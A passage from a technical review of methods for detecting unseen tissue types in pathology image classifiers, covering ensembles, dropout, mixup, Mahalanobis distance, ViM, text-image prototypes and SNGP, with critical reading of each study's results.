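If *λ* is 0.7, the network might train on a blend of 70% tumor patch and 30% normal patch, with a target tumor probability of 0.7. It learns to predict intermediate probabilities for images between the classes. Researchers draw *λ* at random for each pair. Thagaard and colleagues used a distribution that mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates.

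They scored every method by its highest softmax probability, first averaging the predictions if a method made several. The ensemble score therefore couldn't distinguish between the first two patches in the invented example.

| Method | AUROC, all squamous carcinomas | FPR95, all | AUROC, well-differentiated only | FPR95, well-differentiated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.641 | 97.6% | 0.706 | 90.9% |
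| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.598 | 99.3% | 0.675 | 84.8% |
| Five-member ensemble | 0.732 | 92.6% | 0.816 | 71.1% |
| Mixup | 0.863 | 47.5% | 0.865 | 44.6% |

The ensemble beat the single network, but it would have been almost useless as an alarm. Its FPR95 of about 93% probably means that a threshold catching 95% of the carcinoma patches would also flag about 93% of the familiar ones. Thagaard and colleagues don't state which class they treated as the one to be detected, but their precision figures only make sense if it was unseen tissue.

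Well-differentiated squamous carcinomas look more like normal squamous cells and so resemble adenocarcinoma less. The ensemble's AUROC rose to 0.816 on these cases, as expected if poorly differentiated tumors share more of the cues that the networks had learned. However, this result is based on only five slides.

The networks also remained good at labeling the new carcinoma as tumor. The ensemble correctly classified 89.7% of patches on the slides with squamous carcinoma and their normal counterparts, compared with 78.1% on slides from patients with colon adenocarcinoma, which is nominally closer to the training data because it is the same broad type of cancer. If "tumor" means any cancer, the networks generalized well to squamous carcinoma and had little reason to be uncertain, but the same predictions were confidently wrong if it means breast metastasis.

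Mixup, which needs only one network, was by a wide margin the best method for detecting the unseen carcinoma. But when Thagaard and colleagues tested how well each method's uncertainty identified misclassified patches, mixup was the worst of the four on both the CAMELYON16 test slides and the colon slides. It also had the lowest classification accuracy on CAMELYON16, at 86.5% compared with 90.5% for the single network. Choosing the method that best found mistakes on either set would therefore have meant rejecting the best detector of the unseen carcinoma.

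The familiar slides in this comparison came from one hospital and the squamous carcinomas from another, so differences in staining or scanning could have raised or lowered the AUROC. The second hospital also supplied 40 normal slides, which could have served as a control by showing how uncertain the networks were about ordinary tissue from that hospital.

The groups also differed in composition, because the researchers used only tumor regions from the squamous slides, while the familiar set contained both normal and tumor tissue. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues later found that high entropy combined with a low tumor score was more common in tumor patches than in healthy ones. Some of the apparent novelty could therefore reflect the difference between tumor and normal tissue. Comparing unseen tumor only with familiar tumor would avoid this problem.

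Thagaard and colleagues still considered deep-learning algorithms ready for clinical use, with reliable uncertainty estimates, as long as hospitals apply them only to the diagnostic task and organ they were trained on. But they concluded that "one should not expect current methods to alarm novel abnormalities".

### Lymphoma and multi-head networks

In the same year, Linmans and colleagues got more encouraging results from the lymphoma test described earlier. The table gives their figures, with intervals in parentheses.

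| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% (25.1–65.4) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% (26.9–68.2) |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% (24.0–62.5) |
| One network with ten heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% (12.0–46.2) |

The multi-head network had the best estimates and used a fraction of the ensemble's compute. But the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, particularly if every method was tested on the same slides. An interval for the difference in AUROC between two methods would be more informative.

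The evidence that specialization helps is also modest. In an earlier version of the abstract, Linmans and colleagues reported that the special training loss raised the AUROC from 0.874 to 0.887. This gain of 0.013 is much smaller than the 0.049 gap between the ten-head network and the ensemble. The earlier abstract also gives 0.865 for Monte Carlo dropout, while the published version gives 0.883. This change moves dropout from just below the ensemble to just above it.

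Even the single network detected lymphoma far better here than Thagaard's single network detected squamous carcinoma. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the type of tissue may have contributed. Lymphoma consists of abnormal immune cells, so it could resemble a normal node in some respects and a metastasis in others. It would then fall between the two known classes, where softmax probabilities are least certain, while squamous carcinoma may fall on the tumor side, where the probability of tumor is high.

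Monte Carlo dropout was worse than a single network in Thagaard's test and better in this one. One possible reason for the poor result is that Thagaard and colleagues applied dropout only right before the final layer. All 50 passes therefore started from the same representation of the patch and differed only in which parts of it reached the output. They suspected that this was too weak to act as an ensemble, although other versions of dropout made no difference in their early experiments.

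In 2023, Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues tested these methods on whole slides, including the biopsies with colon tissue described earlier. Deep ensembles were best at detecting far OOD tissue, but multi-head networks trained for diversity could outperform them on a harder near OOD task. This fits the explanation based on shared cues. Members of an ordinary ensemble may disagree about plainly different tissue, but may disagree about tissue close to a known class only if they were trained to differ. The whole-slide scores also depend on how the software combines patch uncertainties.

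The choice of unseen images can make this kind of test much easier. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Lung Carcinoma Classification* (Fayjie, Borah and colleagues, 2024) used entropy to evaluate dropout and ensembles trained on lung adenocarcinoma. The unseen images included squamous carcinoma and colon adenocarcinoma, but also chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia. A pathology system should reject X-rays, but software could do that by checking the file type, and rejecting X-rays is no evidence that an ensemble can recognize that a tumor is unfamiliar.

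### Finding errors at a new hospital

Many ensemble studies in pathology test only whether uncertainty is higher when the classifier is wrong. Every test image in these studies belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so none shows an unseen tissue type.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues ran this test on their CAMELYON16 networks, first with other CAMELYON16 slides and then with 114 lymph-node slides from a hospital in Sweden. They compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout and *test-time augmentation*, in which one network classifies 50 randomly altered copies of a patch. These are their AUROCs for finding errors at a tumor threshold of 0.5.

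| Score | CAMELYON16 | Swedish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble, average probability | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.818 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Test-time augmentation, average probability | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.626 | 0.592 |

Mutual information was the ensemble's best score on familiar slides, but on the Swedish slides it did slightly worse than a single network's softmax. The classifier was about 91–92% accurate on both sets. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues concluded that only the score based on the average probability consistently outperformed the single network on the Swedish slides.

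There is a problem with that conclusion, though. They calculated the average-probability score as

$$u = 1 - 2(\bar s - 0.5)^2$$

where *s̄* is the average tumor probability. Like entropy with two classes, this depends only on the distance between the average and 0.5. The two scores should therefore rank every patch in the same order and have the same AUROC. On CAMELYON16 they do, to three decimal places, for all three methods. On the Swedish slides they don't, and the formulas can't explain why. Unless the two rows used different patches or predictions, or rounding created many ties, at least one of them is probably wrong. It would be unwise to prefer one formula over the other on this evidence.

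The ensemble's outputs seemed to vary by similar amounts on the CAMELYON16 and Swedish slides. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found this discouraging because they wanted uncertainty to reveal the effects of a new hospital. For a novelty detector that should ignore harmless laboratory variation, the same result could be desirable. It could also mean that the ensemble is insensitive to change in general, and a study without unseen tissue can't distinguish between these explanations.

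They also tested lobular carcinoma, a less common breast cancer, as an example of a subtype underrepresented in training. The label "tumor" is still correct, so this is a class-conditional shift. The ensemble made more errors on lobular cancers than on the more common ductal ones, and it was worse at detecting those errors. Classification accuracy fell from 94% to 82%, and the AUROC for finding errors fell from 0.842 to 0.678. At a tumor threshold of 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on lobular cancer, the AUROC was only 0.593.

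Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, separated a change of hospital from a change of scanner. They used 50 CAMELYON17 slides with annotated metastases from five Dutch hospitals. In the weaker shift, the test slides came from two new hospitals, but the training set included slides from the same type of scanner. In the stronger shift, they trained only on slides from 3DHistech scanners and tested on those from Philips and Hamamatsu scanners.

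For each method, they removed the most uncertain patches first, plotted the classifier's balanced accuracy on the rest, and measured the area under that curve. A larger area is better.

| Method, weaker shift | Familiar hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.913 | 0.949 |

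The methods differed very little, and all of them did better at the new hospitals. Even under the stronger shift, the single network's area was 0.906 at familiar hospitals and 0.940 at new ones. The new slides were presumably easier to classify, since the familiar test set contained only two slides from each hospital. This makes it hard to tell from the two columns how much the shift reduced performance.

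Mehrtens and colleagues found that rejecting uncertain patches reliably improved accuracy in both settings, and that ensembles generally gave better uncertainty estimates. Dropout performed much better than in Pocevičiūtė's study. Mehrtens and colleagues applied it after each block of the network instead of only before the output, so the representations also varied between passes. This supports the idea that placement contributed to dropout's poor results in the earlier study, although the two studies also used different networks and measures.

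These studies support using an ensemble to send doubtful cases to a pathologist. They can't show what happens when all five networks confidently classify a patch of lymphoma as normal. Such a patch would be among the last an uncertainty-based system would remove.

### Ensembles of foundation models

Newer ensembles can combine foundation models that different groups pretrained on different images. This could make the models' mistakes less similar than those of five identical networks. Tchokponhoue and colleagues combined five such models, including Virchow2, CONCH-v1.5 and Hibou-L. They kept the foundation models fixed and trained a separate attention-based slide classifier on each model's representations.

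Their system then encourages the five classifiers to agree. Each classifier learns from the correct label and from its peers' predictions, with an additional loss for differing from them. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that for *K* classifiers, mutual information on a slide is limited by this disagreement loss:

$$I \le \frac{K-1}{K^2}\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

With five classifiers, mutual information is at most 0.16 times the loss on the same slide. As training reduces the loss, it also reduces the maximum possible disagreement on the training slides. The loss on an unseen tumor could still be high, so the result doesn't limit disagreement there in advance. But classifiers that have learned to agree may also agree on new tissue, which would weaken the signal a novelty detector needs. The researchers acknowledge that too much alignment may harm uncertainty estimates, and they introduce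 part of it gradually.

They scored slides by total entropy and tested whether it was higher for errors. On prostate biopsies, a randomly chosen error had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct prediction about 82–83% of the time (their reported Cliff's delta of 0.65 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.825). When they trained on CAMELYON16 and tested on CAMELYON17, the best version of their system reached 0.83 on the same scale and outperformed both Monte Carlo dropout and a conventional ensemble based on one foundation model.

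This was only partly a test of new hospitals. Thagaard and colleagues count five hospitals across the two CAMELYON collections, so CAMELYON17 includes the two that supplied CAMELYON16. The result is good evidence that a varied ensemble can find classification errors, but it provides no direct evidence about unseen tumors because all the slides fit the classifier's labels.

Variety among foundation models may also cause false alarms. As described earlier, Hibou-L and Virchow2 differed greatly in how strongly the medical center affected distances between their CAMELYON patches. If the scanner changes one classifier's prediction but not another's, the ensemble will disagree about harmless laboratory variation. How often this happens needs to be measured, and training a separate classifier on each model could reduce it by discarding hospital-related features.

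*Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* describes an ensemble that segments collagen in liver biopsies from four groups of patients. The color of the collagen stain varied widely between the groups. The ensemble was less accurate in a group that it hadn't seen in training, but its uncertainty maps still helped to locate unreliable areas. Responding to stain variation was useful here because the variation had made the measurements less accurate, but the same response would be a false alarm on a slide that the ensemble still segmented correctly.

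Some developers supplement disagreement with a separate OOD detector. Tchokponhoue and colleagues describe PICTURE, a 2025 system that distinguishes glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, from diseases that resemble it. PICTURE combines an ensemble of several foundation models with a detector that models the distribution of familiar cases. This detector could override a unanimous ensemble if a slide looked unlike the training data.

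Few studies make direct comparisons on unseen tumors. None of the 40 existing detectors in the 2026 benchmark by Kahya and colleagues is a deep ensemble or uses Monte Carlo dropout, so the benchmark doesn't test whether either method has improved with foundation models, despite its large collection of held-out cancers. Oh and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles on held-out classes, and included scores based on feature distance.

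## Scoring novelty by distance in feature space

Distance scores measure novelty one step earlier than ensemble scores, using the representation that a network produces before its final layer computes the logits. All five networks in an ensemble might confidently label a squamous carcinoma "tumor" even though the carcinoma's representation lies far from every metastasis in the training set.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains how the final layer loses this information. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, plus a constant, so any change that preserves these sums also preserves the prediction. ResNet-18 represents a patch as 512 numbers, so with two labels the logits depend on only two directions in a 512-dimensional space. A lymphoma could differ from normal nodes in the other 510 directions and still get the same logits.

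A new stain or scanner can also move an image along those directions, so the usefulness of a distance score depends on how much weight it gives each direction.

### Mahalanobis distance

The most obvious score is the straight-line distance from an image's representation to the average representation of the nearest class. This distance treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance instead measures displacement in a given direction relative to how much the training images vary in that direction.

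Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used it to detect novel inputs to classifiers that others had already trained. They average the representations *h* of the training images in each class *c* to get a mean, *μ*. They then calculate one covariance matrix for all classes, which records how far the *N* training images scatter around their own class means:

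$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The novelty of a new image is its squared distance from the closest class mean, scaled by the inverse of that matrix:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Because of the inverse, a displacement counts for less in directions where the training images already vary a lot.

"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" reports a test in which a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object had to recognize images of house numbers as novel. AUROC was 0.899 with the highest softmax probability and 0.939 with Mahalanobis distance. It rose to 0.991 when the researchers combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each test image to bring it closer to the nearest class. I would be cautious about copying the multi-layer version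 in pathology, because early layers respond mostly to color and fine texture, which also change with the stain and the scanner.

The class labels in the formula add little to detection. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tests a version that ignores the classes and measures distance from the training set as a whole. This version detected novel images almost as well as the original.

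### A stain axis and a morphology axis

Suppose a representation contains only two numbers, one for stain and one for morphology, the shape and arrangement of the cells. If the two vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance from a class mean is

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{stain}}}{\sigma_{\text{stain}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{morphology}}}{\sigma_{\text{morphology}}}\right)^2}$$

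where Δ is the displacement along an axis and *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) of the training images along it. This is the square root of the score above, so it ranks images in the same order.

The training images have a spread of 0.5 along the morphology axis. Their spread along the stain axis is 3 if they come from many laboratories, but only 0.3 if they come from one.

| Test image | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis, many laboratories | Mahalanobis, one laboratory |
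|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue, displaced by 3 along the stain axis | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Unseen tumor, displaced by 1.5 along the morphology axis | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Straight-line distance gives the harmless stain change twice the tumor's novelty score. With training data from many laboratories, Mahalanobis distance reverses that order, and a threshold of 2 would separate the two images correctly. With training data from one laboratory, the same formula gives the stain change more than three times the tumor's score. Any threshold that flags the tumor then also flags the familiar tissue with the stain change.

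The variety has to exist within each class, because the covariance matrix measures scatter around the class means. If every normal slide came from one hospital and every metastasis from another, training on two hospitals would give little protection, because the difference between the hospitals would move the two means apart without widening the spread around either.

The example assumes that stain and morphology lie on separate axes, but real tumors can change both. A tumor with unusually dark nuclei takes up more hematoxylin, and if that moved it by 1.5 along the stain axis, its score after training on many laboratories would be only 0.5. The wide spread that makes harmless stains look familiar would make this tumor look familiar too. De Jong and colleagues warned about this overlap between hospital and disease features.

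A new laboratory can also fall outside the range of the training laboratories. With a stain spread of 3, a displacement of 12 scores 4, higher than the tumor. A new scanner might also change the images in a third direction that barely varied among the training laboratories.

### Nearest neighbors and ViM

Mahalanobis distance represents each class by a single center. This works poorly if a class consists of several separate groups, such as one for each scanner, because the center may lie in an empty region between them. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem by measuring how far a new image lies from its *k*-th closest training image, so an image that falls inside any of the groups gets a low novelty score.

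Setting *k* above 1 stops one odd training image from making a strange test image look familiar. Oh and colleagues set *k* to about 2.5 times the number of classes, or 15 for a classifier with six. With *k* at 15, adding a few slides from a new laboratory may not be enough to make its images look familiar, unless those slides supply at least 15 patches that resemble the one being tested.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines distance with the classifier's logits. Wang and colleagues first find the directions in which the training representations vary most, called the principal subspace. They split the representation of each new image into a part inside this subspace and a remainder, the residual *r*. They then multiply the residual's length by a constant, *α*, chosen so that its average over the training images equals the average highest logit. The result serves as the logit of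 an imaginary extra class, and the softmax probability of that class is the novelty score:

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}$$

The table uses logits from earlier examples and assumes an average scaled residual of 2.0.

| Patch | Logits for "tumor" and "normal" | Scaled residual | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metastasis | 2.0, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
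| Lymphoma that fits neither label | −3.0, −4.5 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Unseen tumor with exaggerated tumor cues | 6.0, −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| The same tumor with a larger residual | 6.0, −1.0 | 6.0 | 0.50 |

Softmax alone gives the metastasis and the lymphoma the same probability of "tumor", 0.82. ViM separates them even though their residuals are equal, because the lymphoma's logits are low. But high logits also lower the score of a tumor that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. That tumor's residual has to be three times the average for it to score even slightly above an ordinary metastasis.

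ViM also depends on how varied the training laboratories are. The two-axis example shows this when the training images are centered on the origin and only one principal direction is kept. With many laboratories, that direction is the stain axis, so the residual is 0 for the new stain and 1.5 for the tumor. With one laboratory, morphology varies more than stain and becomes the principal direction, so the residual is 3 for the new stain and 0 for the tumor, even though the tumor should have the larger residual. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and Oh and colleagues kept about half of them, so the effect would rarely be this complete.

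On four sets of everyday images, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 with one large network, compared with 0.866 for the best alternative. The residual alone did worse on a set of plant and animal photographs, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between species. Breast tumors may be similarly hard to tell apart.

### Held-out breast lesions and colorectal tissue

Oh and colleagues compared these scores with a deep ensemble on two public collections of H&E patches. BreakHis contains eight kinds of breast lesion, four benign and four malignant. In each of four rounds, they trained classifiers on six kinds and held out one benign and one malignant kind as unseen tissue. NCT-CRC contains nine kinds of colorectal tissue, including tumor, muscle, fat and empty background. Here they held out three kinds at a time. They ran every round ten times with different random seeds.

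They tested nine detectors that need only one network, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbors, ViM, the highest softmax probability and the highest logit. They scored the four-network ensemble by entropy and by mutual information.

The table gives AUROC for some of their networks. Earlier researchers had applied SwAV and Barlow Twins, two methods of pretraining without labels, to 19 million pathology patches. The other two networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

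| Network and test | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | ViM | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SwAV, BreakHis | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.754 | **0.864** | 0.839 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV, NCT-CRC | 0.809 | 0.875 | 0.870 | **0.886** | 0.844 | 0.786 |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins, NCT-CRC | 0.818 | 0.878 | **0.921** | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.842 |
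| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, NCT-CRC | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.872 | **0.907** | 0.874 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, BreakHis | 0.649 | 0.489 | 0.641 | 0.486 | **0.672** | 0.496 |

With SwAV pretraining, a single network scored by ViM detected unseen tissue better than four networks scored by their disagreement. But the ranking changed with the network and the dataset, and Oh and colleagues found no detector that was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbor distance was the best of these scores in one setting and worse than plain softmax in another.

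Distances are of little use if the network hasn't learned to tell the familiar tissues apart. The network in the bottom row classified only 44% of familiar BreakHis patches correctly, and both Mahalanobis distance and ViM performed slightly worse than chance.

Mutual information often did worse than entropy, even though it is the score designed to isolate gaps in what the networks have learned. Oh and colleagues call this a contradiction but see no practical harm in using entropy unless many images are ambiguous.

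ViM tended to be best at finding unseen classes, followed by nearest neighbors and Mahalanobis distance. The order was different for detecting the classifier's mistakes on altered images. With SwAV on NCT-CRC, the prediction rejection ratio was 63% for ensemble entropy and 62% for softmax, compared with 53% for ViM and 52% for Mahalanobis distance. Oh and colleagues found that ViM and softmax together matched or outperformed the ensemble with a fraction of the computation, although the ensemble classified images more accurately.

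The benchmark provides much less evidence about new laboratories. Oh and colleagues only simulated laboratory variation, at one severity, and used the altered images to test whether each score detected the classifier's mistakes. They didn't report how many correctly classified images would pass a threshold set to catch unseen tissue. In the tests of unseen tissue, familiar and unseen patches came from the same public collection, so these tests didn't measure whether ViM could distinguish a new tumor from a new stain.

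### Separate thresholds for separate tissues

In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to images of mouse livers from drug studies. Their network labels each pixel as healthy tissue, one of eight known lesions, or no tissue. They held out two categories as unseen: apoptosis (the death of individual cells) and artifacts such as folds, blur and contamination.

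A single threshold worked badly because the known lesions usually lay farther from their class means than healthy tissue did. One likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance uses the same covariance matrix for every class. Healthy tissue made up about three-quarters of the annotated training pixels, so the matrix would mostly describe how healthy tissue varies.

Graf and colleagues instead gave each class its own threshold. After the network predicts a pixel's class, the software measures the distance from the pixel's representation to that class's mean. It flags the pixel if that distance is larger than it was for 99.6% of the training and validation pixels predicted to be in the same class. The team also rescaled every representation to length 1, because these lengths can vary a lot in transformers.

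| Result on the test slides | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesions flagged as unknown | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| Unseen findings labeled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Unseen findings labeled healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Healthy tissue labeled abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

Separate thresholds made the detector far better at recognizing known lesions but worse at identifying unseen findings as new. This is a reasonable tradeoff for drug screening, because tissue with any lesion label goes to a pathologist. The system labeled 30% of the pixels from unseen findings as healthy when it used softmax instead of distance.

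The overall figure for unseen findings may hide poor results for apoptosis. Artifacts made up about 85% of the unseen pixels in the test set. If every unseen pixel that the system mislabeled as a known lesion or healthy tissue had been apoptosis, it would have missed about 70% of the apoptosis pixels with the same overall result. This is only an upper limit, but separate figures for artifacts and apoptosis would be much more useful.

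The results also depended on averaging 36 shifted views of each image tile, which took an estimated 83 minutes per slide, compared with about 3 minutes for a single view. With one view and separate thresholds, the share of unseen pixels labeled as something familiar rose from 11% to 21%.

In this study, a larger distance didn't mean greater medical importance. The average distance was about 7,200 for artifacts such as folds and smudges, 4,400 for apoptosis (a form of cell death) and 1,000 for familiar classes. The detector also flagged some healthy liver cells that had used up their glycogen, a stored form of sugar. These cells look denser and pinker than most of the healthy cells in the training set.

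Graf and colleagues argue that flagging the glycogen-depleted cells was not an error because the cells differed from the training data. For a detector meant to find missing diagnoses, flagging them would be a false alarm, since "healthy" was the right label. This is the same problem as in the two-axis example, with glycogen in place of stain. Adding more depleted cells to the training set would probably reduce these false alarms. The study provides no evidence about a change of scanner, because every slide came from the same scanner model.

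### Similarity to text and image prototypes

A prototype is a representation that stands for a whole class. Prototype scores usually compare it with a new image's representation by cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two representations but not their lengths. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Some pathology foundation models place images and text in a shared space, so a prototype can be computed from a written description. *In or Out?* (2023) describes an earlier method for photographs, maximum concept matching, which compares an image with the class names and applies softmax to the similarities. Softmax discards the overall level of the similarities, as it does with logits.

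The detector by Kahya and colleagues, called ZIO, keeps that level. Its name stands for "Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot", because it uses a text description and one example slide for each class. Their main version works on whole-slide representations from TITAN:

1. For each diagnosis, they insert its name and synonyms into sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". TITAN converts the sentences into representations, which they average and rescale to length 1.
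2. They take one slide with that diagnosis, convert it into the same shared space and rescale it to length 1.
3. They average the text and image prototypes with equal weight and rescale the result.
4. They compare a new slide with every combined prototype and use the highest similarity as its score.

In symbols, with *z* for the new slide and *w* for the combined prototypes, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_c\, z^\top w_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{w_c^{\text{text}} + w_c^{\text{image}}}{\lVert w_c^{\text{text}} + w_c^{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

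A slide with similarities of 0.60 to adenocarcinoma and 0.45 to squamous cell carcinoma would score 0.60, and the detector would flag it if the threshold were above that. Kahya and colleagues call the method training-free because it adjusts no network weights. Setting the threshold still requires a collection of familiar slides, because one slide per class is too few to estimate where 95% of familiar scores fall.

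The next table gives their results with the two common lung cancers as the familiar classes. The unseen slides came from the CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO collections.

| Unseen slides | AUROC, text only | AUROC, image only | AUROC, ZIO | FPR95, ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (CPTAC) | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.951 | 25.1% |
| Pancreatic cancer (TCGA) | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 17.3% |
| Uterine cancer (CPTAC) | 0.879 | 0.902 | 0.937 | 37.7% |
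| Melanoma (TCGA) | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.945 | 34.1% |
| Immunohistochemistry (PLCO) | 0.9996 | 0.971 | 0.9996 | 0.1% |

Combining text and images helped on all four cancers. Kahya and colleagues also reversed the stain test, making immunohistochemistry the familiar stain and H&E the unseen one, and the combination was much more reliable than text alone. On H&E slides of brain tumors, the text prototypes had an AUROC of only 0.147, so they usually ranked the unseen stain as more familiar. The combination reached 0.996, although image prototypes alone did slightly better, at 0.9997.

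The choice of example slide makes a large difference. The figures above are averages over 30 random choices, but a hospital would use only one. For the CPTAC breast cancers, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around its average of 25%. An unlucky choice could let through more than a third of the breast cancers.

Kahya and colleagues describe the gains from extra example slides as marginal, which is mostly fair for average AUROC, but extra slides also make the result more predictable. In a version that uses CONCH patch representations, going from one slide per class to 50 raised the AUROC on TCGA pancreatic cancer from 0.888 to 0.934 and cut its standard deviation from 0.070 to 0.012.

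That version selects the ten patches most similar to the text prototype and was less reliable overall. On CPTAC colon cancer, it had an AUROC of 0.812 and an FPR95 of 80%, compared with 0.987 and 6% for the whole-slide version.

Rare lung cancers were harder to detect than most cancers of other organs. With TCGA lung cancers as the familiar classes, ZIO's AUROC was 0.870 on 115 slides of rarer types, such as small-cell carcinoma, compared with 0.797 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.792 for ViM. On benign lung conditions that resemble cancer, ZIO reached 0.973 and Mahalanobis distance 0.744, although these slides came from different collections than the familiar ones.

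Kahya and colleagues tested on brain tumor slides from a single collection, using seven rare types as the familiar classes and 118 other types as unseen tissue. The whole-slide version had an AUROC of 0.926 but accepted 28% of the unseen tumors as familiar at the 95% threshold.

### Is ZIO better than Mahalanobis distance?

ZIO outperformed all 40 existing detectors on average, but the comparison may have put them at a disadvantage. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the foundation-model representations and applied the existing detectors to that network instead of directly to the representations. Each representation is a list of 768 numbers, which the team reshaped into an image one pixel high. ResNets detect patterns among neighboring pixels, but neighboring numbers in a representation have no spatial relationship.

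They made this choice because most of the detectors were designed for ResNets, and several need access to a network's inner layers. But Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors need only a set of representations, so both could have run on TITAN's output without the extra network.

The image-only prototypes give some idea of how much this mattered, because they measure similarity in TITAN's shared space.

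| Detector | Breast (TCGA), whole-slide version | Breast (TCGA), patch version | Pancreas (CPTAC), whole-slide version | Pancreas (CPTAC), patch version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.781 | 0.612 | 0.809 | 0.644 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.792 | 0.594 | 0.809 | 0.493 |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.788 | 0.874 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.936 | 0.713 | 0.911 | 0.618 |
| Image prototype, one slide per class | 0.929 | 0.767 | 0.940 | 0.894 |
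| ZIO | 0.955 | 0.901 | 0.966 | 0.965 |

In the whole-slide version, ZIO with one example slide per class did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, which used a ResNet-18 trained on 1,293 slides. This suggests that much of ZIO's lead over the other detectors comes from working directly in the foundation model's feature space. Kahya and colleagues attribute the lead to ZIO itself, since every method started from the same representations. But the ResNet-18, which they trained only to separate two lung cancers, could still have lost information from those representations.

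Mahalanobis distance was still a strong detector here, well ahead of softmax in the whole-slide version. Its score on pancreatic cancer fell from 0.911 in the whole-slide version to 0.618 in the patch version, although the formula and slides were the same. A fairer test would apply it directly to TITAN's representations, using all the available training slides, and compare it with ZIO. For now, the evidence is stronger for measuring distance in a good foundation model's feature space than for choosing prototypes over other distance scores.

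### Training a network to preserve distances

The scores described so far use features the model has already learned, but developers can also train a classifier so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) reports that one such method outperformed both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on clinical pathology images. But it also reports that every method tested became less accurate and less well calibrated on novel samples, and that rejecting such samples with an uncertainty threshold has limits.

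*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a widely used distance-aware method that makes two changes to an ordinary network. Spectral normalization limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, which helps keep very different images from getting similar representations. A Gaussian process replaces the final layer and predicts a range of plausible logits instead of single values. This range widens as an image's representation gets farther from those of the training images.

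An ordinary final layer gives the exaggerated tumor in the ViM example a probability of 0.999. An SNGP could give the same mean logits with high variance, which would move its final probability closer to 0.5.

Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, tested SNGP on six datasets of white blood cells, amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain) and colorectal tissue. SNGP classified familiar images about as well as an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout, and detected novel images significantly better than either. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP detects novelty as well as deep ensembles do, with close to the computation of one network, but can't capture disagreement between networks that have learned different solutions.

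SNGP's usefulness for pathology also depends on which distances the network preserves. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that distance between raw images isn't always meaningful, although training encourages the network to learn a space where it is. A new stain changes almost every pixel in a patch, while a few malignant cells change only a small area. A network that preserves pixel distances too closely could be more uncertain about a new stain than about cancer, unless its training slides include stain variation that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

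## Scoring novelty with models of familiar tissue

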